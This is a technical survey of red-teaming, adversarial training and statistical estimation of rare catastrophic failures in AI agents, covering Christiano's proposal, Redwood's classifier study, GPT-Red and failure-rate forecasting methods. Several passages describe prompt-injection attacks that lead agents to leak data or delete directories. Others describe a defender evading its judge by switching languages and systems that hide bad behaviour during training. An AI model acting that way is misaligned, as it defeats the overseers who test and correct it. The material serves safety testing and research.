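The exhaustive search makes the method impractical. If the environment can respond in two ways at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences to search. Christiano's practical version uses an adversary, a second model that plays the part of the environment. The adversary earns +1 if the agent's behaviour is catastrophic and −1 if it is not. Each catastrophe goes into the agent's training data, and the agent starts a real episode only after the adversary has failed N times in a row to cause a catastrophe.

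If this adversary loses 1,000 games in a row against an unchanged agent, its chance of winning a game is probably below 0.3%. The agent's failure rate in use may be different, so this result is reassuring only if the adversary is better at causing catastrophes than the real environment is. Christiano saw serious problems with red-teaming and did not think it could work on its own, but he thought it could be combined with other techniques.

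### The bandit version and its sample cost

A bandit version of the model shows how much good red-teaming could save. The learner has K arms, each a complete policy. It can test them without causing real harm during an exploration phase, then must commit to one. An arm's value is its average reward, at most b, minus its catastrophe probability divided by a risk tolerance τ. A tolerance of one in a million therefore means a penalty of a million points per catastrophe.

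To find an arm within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, a standard bandit algorithm needs a number of trials of order

$$\frac{K\,(b+1/\tau)^2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

In the red-teaming version, the learner also has a guess about which inputs lead each arm to catastrophe. The guess is accurate to within a factor a if it gives every input at least 1/a of that input's true share of the arm's catastrophes. The learner measures rewards on ordinary inputs and risks on inputs drawn from the guess. It reweights the risks, as in importance sampling, and caps the penalty at a(ε + b). The number of trials then falls to order

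$$\frac{K\,\big(b+a(\epsilon+b)\big)^2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The cap makes this possible because it removes the enormous range of the penalties without letting a dangerous arm pass as a good one. The model assumes that at least one arm is perfectly safe, so an arm that scores close to the best must have an average capped penalty below ε + b. An arm whose true average penalty was ε + b or more would also have an average capped penalty of at least ε + b, so the learner would reject it.

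The table gives the order of magnitude for ten arms, with b = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and τ = 10⁻⁶.

| Accuracy of the guess | Trials needed, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| No guess | 3,000 trillion |
| Within a factor of 1,000 | 3.6 billion |
| Within a factor of 100 | 37 million |
| Within a factor of 10 | 430,000 |

The comparison overstates the advantage of red-teaming, because the standard algorithm doesn't use the fact that one arm is perfectly safe. A learner that used this fact could discard each arm after its first catastrophe. It would need about 30 million ordinary trials per arm, or 300 million for all ten, to rule out a catastrophe probability above one in ten million, the largest that fits within ε here.

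The same rule needs far fewer trials with a good guess if the arms always fail on their bad inputs. When the guess is accurate to within a factor of 10, at least one test input in ten causes a catastrophe in a faulty arm, so about 30 trials per arm are enough. If the arms fail with the same tiny probability on every input, as policy A does, the guess doesn't help, and each arm still needs 30 million trials.

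The assumptions are demanding. The guess has to give some probability to every input on which any arm could fail, and the learner has to know how often each input occurs in real use. Exploration also has to be harmless, which it would not be if a system could act outside its test environment.

### Searching with weaker versions of the agent

In 2018, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* studied how to search for failures when there are almost none to learn from. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other was the simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. After training on fewer than 300,000 episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so its own falls were too few to guide a search.

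Earlier versions of the same agents had failed much more often. The researchers used records from throughout training to teach a network to predict failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They then drew many ordinary starting conditions, ran the final agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows results for the median agent of the five tested in each setting.

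| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time for random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time for guided search, including training the network | About 6 minutes | About 76 minutes |

The method assumes that weaker versions fail for the same reasons as the final one. If an early version of the support agent deletes data once in 1,000 tasks and the final version deletes it once in a million on the same kinds of task, the early version supplies 1,000 times as many examples. But if the early agent deleted data because it didn't know the commands, and the final agent deletes it because it misreads dates, the network will direct the search to the wrong tasks.

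The agents in the paper were not retrained on the failures that the guided search found, so the results do not show whether such training would help. They are evidence that a red team can find rare failures, at least when those failures depend on the starting conditions.

### Redwood's test of adversarial training

Redwood Research tested the training step four years later in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used a language model that added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and they counted any new injury to a character as a catastrophe. They left the story model unchanged and trained a classifier to reject continuations with injuries, so the experiment tested a text filter, not policy gradient training.

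Contractors wrote stories that contained injuries but that the classifier would accept. Over three rounds, the team added to the training data about 1,500 examples written by hand, 12,500 automatic paraphrases and 4,900 examples written with an editing tool. They removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time, so every classifier had the same amount of training data.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
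|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after training, but the miss rate on ordinary text did not measurably change. With two misses in 2,447, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test was too small to detect a moderate improvement, such as a halving. The starting rate was low in large part because the classifiers used a very strict threshold, at which they also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations.

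Later checks were less encouraging. Most tool-written examples contained injuries, but at a cut-off of 50% the classifier rated more than 99% of a held-out set of them as safe, so it had barely learned from the ones in its training data. In about 40 minutes, a team member also used the tool to write an explicitly violent continuation that the classifier accepted even at the strict threshold. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes.

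The team had several explanations. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, so training included few of the worst injuries. Many contractors reused simple tactics that had worked before, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-written examples. The team suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these examples, which would make it more cautious under attack but no safer on ordinary text.

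The small classifier also sometimes failed because it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury. The team suggested that later work should use failures that require competence, because a capable model could avoid such failures by not acting. An agent that knows what a delete command does may therefore be easier to correct than Redwood's classifier was. This doesn't apply to an agent that deletes data because it has misunderstood the task.

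### Training on the output of automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes an input, a target model responds, and a judge scores the response. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attacker for inputs that make the target fail.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) write that an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning tends to repeat almost the same successful attack, while one that is only prompted produces varied attacks that seldom work. They generated many different goals, each with its own scoring rule, and then rewarded the attacker both for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts. The resulting attacks were still effective and considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods.

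The attacker can stay fixed while the defender trains, or the two can learn together. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft paper, describes an earlier system, Self-RedTeam, in which a single model played both roles and learned through a critic-free variant of PPO. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that this system improved safety by 17.33% more than training a defender against a static attacker. A fixed attacker gives the defender less to learn from as the defender improves, just as ordinary sampling does when a failure becomes rare.

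In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used GRPO to train a separate attacker and defender. They trained the attacker first so that the defender would not dominate, then updated the two models in turn. The defender earned rewards for resisting harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones, so refusing everything was a poor strategy. Its safety was competitive with earlier methods, and it kept its general usefulness.

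However, GRPO made the attacks less varied as training went on, and two recent remedies did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the loss of variety may leave the defender less robust to unfamiliar attacks. They also had to guard against errors by the judge. For example, a defender could avoid an accurate score by switching languages, so the training code gave it no reward when too much of its answer to an English request was in another alphabet.

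Finding better attacks does not by itself show that training on them will work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained an attacker that could pursue new goals described in ordinary language, but left the attacker's value for training defenders to future study.

OpenAI has published a much larger test. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of recent GPT-5 models. Many of its targets were agents that read outside material, which might contain hostile instructions. The attacker's goals included exposing private data and making an agent delete a directory, which is close to the support agent's failure. The attacker received no reward if it changed anything a real attacker could not have changed.

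In smaller controlled experiments, the defender's robustness improved fastest and reached the highest level when the attacker kept learning too. Attackers trained against a single defender often ended up using a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders encouraged the attacker to target each one's particular weaknesses, which makes the failures it finds more useful for training.

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. To test whether the correction generalized, the researchers trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held out all agentic coding tasks and one dataset from each broad area of use.

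| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and agentic coding | Resisted more than 50% on every set and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | Resisted all of them, after the correction of one grading error |

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on known failures can correct other failures, including some caused by attacks that are harder to resist. But GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and many of the test attacks, so the tests were not fully independent of the training. GPT-5.6 also differed from earlier models in other parts of its training, which may explain some of its advantage.

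The attack success rates are also far higher than the rate of a rare severe failure. A rate of 4% is 40,000 times as high as one in a million. GPT-Red looked for ways to make an agent misbehave, not for ordinary tasks on which the agent would delete data without any hostile instruction, so its results provide little evidence about whether such accidents became less common.

In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded far more often than human red-teamers had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack it missed. A developer can therefore use automated attacks to get many examples of known kinds of attack and employ people to look for new ones.

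### Objections to adversarial training

The Alignment Research Center lists three ways a system could still behave catastrophically after adversarial training. Users might come across inputs the red team did not consider. People with more resources than the red team might search for harmful inputs. An intelligent system might avoid bad behaviour when it suspects it is in training.

Training on the failures that red-teaming finds may also correct failures on inputs it missed. GPT-5.6's results on held-out attacks support this, while Redwood's results on ordinary text do not. Some failures remained in both cases, so a developer cannot infer from a successful round of adversarial training that the unexplored inputs are safe.

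Developers can answer the objection about resources by expanding their own search. They also have access that outsiders lack. GPT-Red, for instance, often had access to the defender's full sequence of actions and token probabilities. But a moderate increase in difficulty matters little when many people are searching. If each of 100 people needs 44 minutes to find a failure, as Redwood's contractors did after training, the group finds one about every 26 seconds. This objection is weaker for a failure like the support agent's, which happens without an attacker.

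The hardest objection to answer with more red-teaming is that a system may detect when it is being trained. Researchers have found that adversarial training can leave a deliberately planted behaviour in place. More red-teaming helps only if it produces inputs the system cannot distinguish from real use.

The Alignment Research Center replies that even a system very good at detecting tests will occasionally make a mistake. It argues that a deceptive system would take catastrophic actions much more often than a harmless one, even if both rates were tiny, because such actions are too complex for a harmless system to take by accident. The red team may never see a catastrophic action, but an input produced by its method still has some probability of causing one. The center therefore proposes to estimate that probability without having to find an input that causes a catastrophic action.

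This argument works better for an elaborate plan than for deleting a customer's data, which may take only one mistaken command. A well-meaning agent could delete the data by mistake as often as a deceptive one did so deliberately, so the failure rate alone would not tell them apart. The estimate could also miss a deceptive system that was waiting for an event the red team's process never produces, such as the solution to the cryptographic puzzle.

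## Measuring the failure rate left after training

A developer who has trained against a severe failure has to judge whether the remaining failure rate is low enough for release. The usual evidence is a test in which the failure did not occur.

### What a clean test shows

At a failure rate of p, the chance that N independent episodes all miss the failure is about e^(−pN), which drops to 5% when pN reaches 3. A developer who runs N episodes without a failure can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that

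$$p\;\le\;\frac{3}{N}$$

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

A UK AI Security Institute test in August 2026 used 122 runs. If a test of that size finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 2.5%, or one run in 41.

| Episodes without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Deletions that rate would cause in a billion tasks |
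|---|---|---|
| 122 | 2.5% | 25 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If the test does contain failures, the bound rises to about 4.7/N for one failure and 6.3/N for two.

The bound assumes independent episodes. A million episodes without a failure could consist of 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. That is good evidence against a rare action the policy might take on any task. But if the policy always fails on certain inputs, repeating each task adds nothing, and the test shows only that such inputs make up less than about 0.3% of tasks. Agents that can exchange messages may also fail together, so a thousand of them can provide little more evidence than one.

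The developer also has to test the final model on episodes that were not used for training or for choosing between versions. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions and releases one with a clean result. Even if every version has a true failure rate of 3/N, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Failures that the judge misses also weaken the bound. If it detects only half of them, a clean test supports a bound of 6/N.

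The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. A support agent that deletes data only when customer names look real could pass any number of tests with invented names. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta test, but note that users may later apply a model in new settings and that attackers adapt.

### Why red-team success rates are not deployment rates

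A red team chooses inputs that are likely to cause failures, so developers can learn little from its success rate about failures in ordinary use unless they know how common those inputs are. OpenAI reported that fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6. A 4% success rate would cause four failures per million tasks if one real task in 10,000 contained such an attack, but four per billion if one in ten million did.

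Jones and colleagues point out that searching for failures can mislead, because the search may find failures too rare ever to arise in practice and miss more likely ones by covering the wrong kinds of input or stopping at a poor solution.

A developer can sometimes use a red team's results to estimate how often a model will fail in deployment. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any red-teaming method can serve as the proposal in importance sampling if the developer can calculate each input's probability under the search and in real use. The second probability is easy to calculate when the inputs are random strings of tokens, as in their paper, but nobody has an exact formula for the probability that a customer will write a particular request.

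### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

Even when a test produces no failures, some of its queries may have been more likely to cause one than others. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the failure, and extrapolate from the highest values.

The method has five steps:

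1. Measure the elicitation probability of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high as the i-th of them as S = i/m.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through these ten points.
5. Follow the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, and convert this score back to a probability.

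The last step gives

$$\psi(n)\;=\;-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p(n)\;=\;e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises.

Suppose a developer tests the support agent on 1,000 tasks. The most dangerous task has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a deletion, the tenth most dangerous has a one-in-a-million chance, and the points between them lie on the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of tasks then multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by two thirds.

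| Number of tasks | Forecast for the most dangerous task |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 45% |

By this forecast, the most dangerous 1% of tasks would together cause about 1.3 deletions in a million tasks. Running each of the 1,000 test tasks once would almost certainly have produced no deletions.

The forecast for the most dangerous task is the level that one query in n exceeds on average. In a deployment of n queries, there is about a 63% chance that at least one exceeds this level, so the forecast isn't an upper limit.

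Jones and colleagues tested the method on their queries about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. They also forecast the highest probability that a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, and these forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

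Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute, although many other sentences would do the same harm. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, but each query needed 100 to 500 samples. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast from 1,000 tasks to a billion would go far beyond the range they checked.

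The method also works only if the scores give some warning of the failure. If the agent always deletes data on one input in a million and never on any other, the scores of 1,000 ordinary tasks contain no information about that input.

### Training models so that the forecast works

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse when such forecasts are too high or too low, and divide the forecast error into several parts.

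Part of the forecast's error comes from fitting a line to only a few points. On average, this makes the forecast too high for nearly any number of points and deployment size that a developer would choose. An overestimate is the safer kind of error, and changing the model does not remove it.

Another part depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, meaning how quickly high scores become rare. The forecast is too high if they become rare faster than the line assumes, and tends to be too low if they become rare more slowly.

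The most dangerous error occurs when the test happens to include none of a rare group of high-risk inputs that appear in deployment. Suppose one support task in 10,000 contains a confusing retention policy that often leads to a deletion. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no such task, but 100,000 real tasks contain about ten. The failure rate estimated from a line fitted to the other tasks will then be far too low, and the error can't be detected from the test results.

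Schwarzer and Niekum propose to change the model until the forecast works. At each training step, they randomly divide a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and compare its predictions with the highest scores in the simulated deployment. The loss is

$$\mathcal L\;=\;\sum_{j\in J}w_j\,\big(\hat Q_j-Y_j\big)^2$$

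Here Y_j is the j-th highest score in the simulated deployment, Q̂_j is the line's prediction for it, and J contains the ranks beyond the range of the test set. The weights w_j give each tenfold increase in deployment size equal importance. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss.

The simplest version often made models predictable by making their risk scores worse, since a forecast that is too high becomes correct if failures increase. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked every part of the update that would raise a task's risk. When the forecast is too low for a dangerous task, the main way left to reduce the error is to make that task safer. They also penalised changes to the model's ordinary behaviour and drew a new random division at every step to stop the model from memorising one.

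The experiments used two small problems. In the first, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had a one-word password in its instructions and had to keep it secret. Most prompts were handwritten attempts to extract the password, and a rare few were attacks that an optimisation program had found. In the second, an agent had to cross a grid. About 0.15% of the grids were full of traps and the rest had none. The score was the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible result. In both problems, the test set usually contained none of the rare cases, but the simulated deployment almost always contained some.

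The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst case. Calibration means correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model, and direct training means training the model to lower its risk on the same tasks.

| Method | Password | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | Under 20 | 6 |
| Direct training | Under 20 | 15 |
| Direct training, then calibration | Under 20 | 26 |
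| Training on the forecast | About 60 | 14 |
| Training on the forecast, then calibration | About 75 | 52 |

Training on the forecast and direct training both made the worst password leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely, but training on the forecast changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations less than a hundredth as much. On the grid, training on the forecast cut the worst shortfall by a factor of 3.5, and direct training cut it by a factor of 2.6. In a short test of the password problem on an 8-billion-parameter model, the methods ranked in the same order, with smaller gains.

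The training pool contained the rare group, so the trainer already had examples of the failure. The tests used new passwords and grids, but the same kinds of attack and trap. The results therefore don't show that the method would make forecasts reliable for a failure nobody has thought of. The method also needs a risk score that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. The probability of a password is such a score, and so is the shortfall on the grids, which the authors could calculate exactly. For a long agent task, a trainer would have to estimate the risk from sampled episodes, which the authors describe as a substantial further step.

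### Drawing rare failures cheaply

Forecasts need elicitation probabilities, and measuring small ones by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. A single answer per query can also be very misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first took one answer to each request, choosing the most probable token at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each.

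| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the last column depend heavily on the judge, which was another model. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did.

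Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to measure the same probabilities with fewer samples. They sampled from a proposal, a version of the model with altered internal activations. To make it, they added the average difference between the activations on safe and unsafe examples while the model was generating text. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they mixed the two models' predictions and sometimes switched back to the original model after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating a failure probability of about one in 10,000 took 500 samples.

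They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise measurement of that probability for one wording of a request is therefore weak evidence about the probability for the next customer's wording.

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson et al., 2026) tests more directly how well a proposal reproduces a model's real failures. Each method receives a model and a program that recognises a certain behaviour, and must build a sampler for that behaviour. At least 10% of the sampler's answers must show the behaviour, and each answer may take at most twice as much compute as an ordinary one. The benchmark then measures whether the answers cover the different forms the behaviour takes in the original model, and whether the original model would plausibly give them.

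Xun and colleagues found the correct probabilities by drawing a billion short answers, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Their 21 tasks involved behaviours that simple text rules can recognise, such as swearing or repeating a word. The probabilities of these behaviours ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

No method was accurate and also used little compute. Methods without training, such as writing a special prompt or altering activations, stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on real examples of the behaviour matched their accuracy only after about a million runs, but then continued to improve. None of the more elaborate training methods was clearly better than this simple fine-tuning.

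In one task, the original model swore in about one in 18,000 answers to a question about slang. The fine-tuned sampler, which used 3.7 million runs, typically made its answers about 70 times as probable as they should have been. A selected prompt took only 19,000 runs to find, but it typically made its answers about 90 billion times as probable as they should have been.

Fine-tuning has little value for measuring the rate if it takes that much compute. Sampling the original model 3.7 million times would produce about 200 examples of swearing, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 7%. The sampler could still be useful for studying the behaviour or for producing many more examples to train on. For a failure that occurs once in a million answers, a million runs would produce only about one example to fine-tune on.

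These results seem less favourable to altered activations than those of Angell and colleagues, but Angell and colleagues tested harmful compliance, sycophancy and invented facts, whereas *PosteriorBench* tests odd habits of wording. Altering activations worked much better for some habits than for others. *PosteriorBench* also scores the whole range of answers instead of a single probability, though Xun and colleagues found that samplers closer to the model's real behaviour gave more accurate estimates of its rate. Letting the original model finish an answer that the sampler had begun improved every method they tried it with.

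The methods without training remained inaccurate on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. All methods did worse on two more complicated behaviours that needed a model to judge them and allowed much longer answers.

### Estimating the rate from the model's internals

Every method so far needs failures or near-failures to measure. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this by analysing the network's internal calculations.

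One of its examples is an action that counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each feature is active on one input in 100, and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate requires only the frequency of each feature, which can be measured on ordinary inputs. But it can be far too low if the features are not independent. If all 20 always occur together, the probability is one in 100.

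Wu and Hilton tested this approach on transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods had to estimate how often, given a random sequence of tokens, the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular one. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton used about four billion samples to establish them, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

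Their main internal method records the network's activations just before the output on 65,536 inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which produces about four billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token.

The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, as the Alignment Research Center also acknowledges. The center is still interested in its approach because some failures have triggers that are almost impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

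Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise both the method and the way Wu and Hilton scored it. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The method also treats uncorrelated parts as independent, although they may still be related, and in practice this led mainly to overestimates.

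An alternative method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It finds the share of internal states that pass a first threshold, then the share of those that pass a higher one, and so on until the event occurs. If a tenth of the remaining states pass at each of nine thresholds, the estimate is one in a billion. At each stage, the method generates new states near those that passed, using a statistical model of typical activations. Any mismatch between that model and the real activations introduces error into the estimate.

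When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than the older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous agent might reasonably prefer overestimates, since they lead to unnecessary testing, while underestimates lead to unexpected harm.

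A method that uses no samples has produced the most striking gains, though only on very simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. The description includes each unit's average activation, how activations vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.

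They tested it on networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the estimates were within 30% for probabilities near two in a million, which is about 100 times lower than sampling could measure. The estimates continued to beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too low for sampling to measure.

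If this method worked for trained models, it could also give developers a new way to correct rare failures. The estimate changes smoothly with the network's weights, so training could lower it directly without sampling a failure. Wu and colleagues used this idea to train a small network to imitate another, and it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Their guarantees apply only to networks with random weights, and the method got worse as the networks became deeper. It cannot yet estimate an agent's failure rate, because an agent has trained weights, inputs without a simple formula and failures that may involve hundreds of actions.

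### Comparing rates before and after training

A report that misbehaviour fell after training is hard to interpret without the number of runs. To show that training made a failure at least F times less likely, starting from a known rate p₀, a clean test needs about

$$N\;=\;\frac{3F}{p_0}$$

episodes.

| Rate before training | Clean episodes to show a tenfold reduction | Clean episodes to show a thousandfold reduction |
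|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 3 million |
| One in a million | 30 million | 3 billion |

With 122 runs and no failures after training, a laboratory could show that a failure rate of 25% had fallen about tenfold. If the rate had been 1% before training, the same result would be weak evidence of improvement, because an unchanged model would produce it about 29% of the time.

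Even a second test with no misses would have been weak evidence that adversarial training had improved Redwood Research's text filter, because a filter with an unchanged miss rate of two in 2,447 would have had about a 14% chance of achieving that result.

The tests before and after training should use the same inputs, judge and tools, or the difference in failure rate may come from something other than training. If training included the test inputs, a lower rate may show only that the model learned those inputs.

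### What to do when the bound is too weak

More testing is the simplest response if episodes are cheap. Lowering the bound from three in a million to three in ten million takes ten million episodes without a failure instead of one million. That costs $100,000 at 1 cent per episode and $100 million at $10 per episode. Importance sampling can reduce the number of episodes needed if the developer has a proposal distribution that covers the likely kinds of failure. A developer can also release a model gradually and keep measuring its failure rate. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and forecasting how much longer the model can run at low risk.

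Limiting the agent's use gives it fewer chances to fail. After N clean test episodes, M real tasks would produce at most about 3M/N failures on average, if the tasks resemble the test. After a million clean episodes, the bound is about 3,000 deletions in a billion tasks, but only 0.03 in 10,000 tasks. The developer can also remove the agent's permission to delete data and have people handle those requests.

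Checking actions before they take effect can prevent harm even if the agent's own failure rate doesn't change. The Alignment Research Center assumes in its main example that checking every output would be too expensive, but a support agent issues few delete commands, so a person or a second system could check each one. If the agent completed a million episodes without a wrongful deletion, and the check stops at least 99% of wrongful deletions, the upper bound on the rate of those that take effect falls from three in a million to three in 100 million.

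To show that the check is this good, the developer would have to test it on about 300 attempted deletions and find that it missed none. The developer could get these attempts from a copy of the agent trained to misbehave, but the real agent's mistakes may be harder to recognise. Keeping every deletion reversible for 30 days would give people another chance to notice a mistake.

If none of these measures reduces the plausible harm to an acceptable level, the remaining option is not to release the agent for that use. For example, a million episodes without a deletion are not enough evidence for release if the developer can tolerate at most one deletion in a billion tasks and has no way to stop or undo one.
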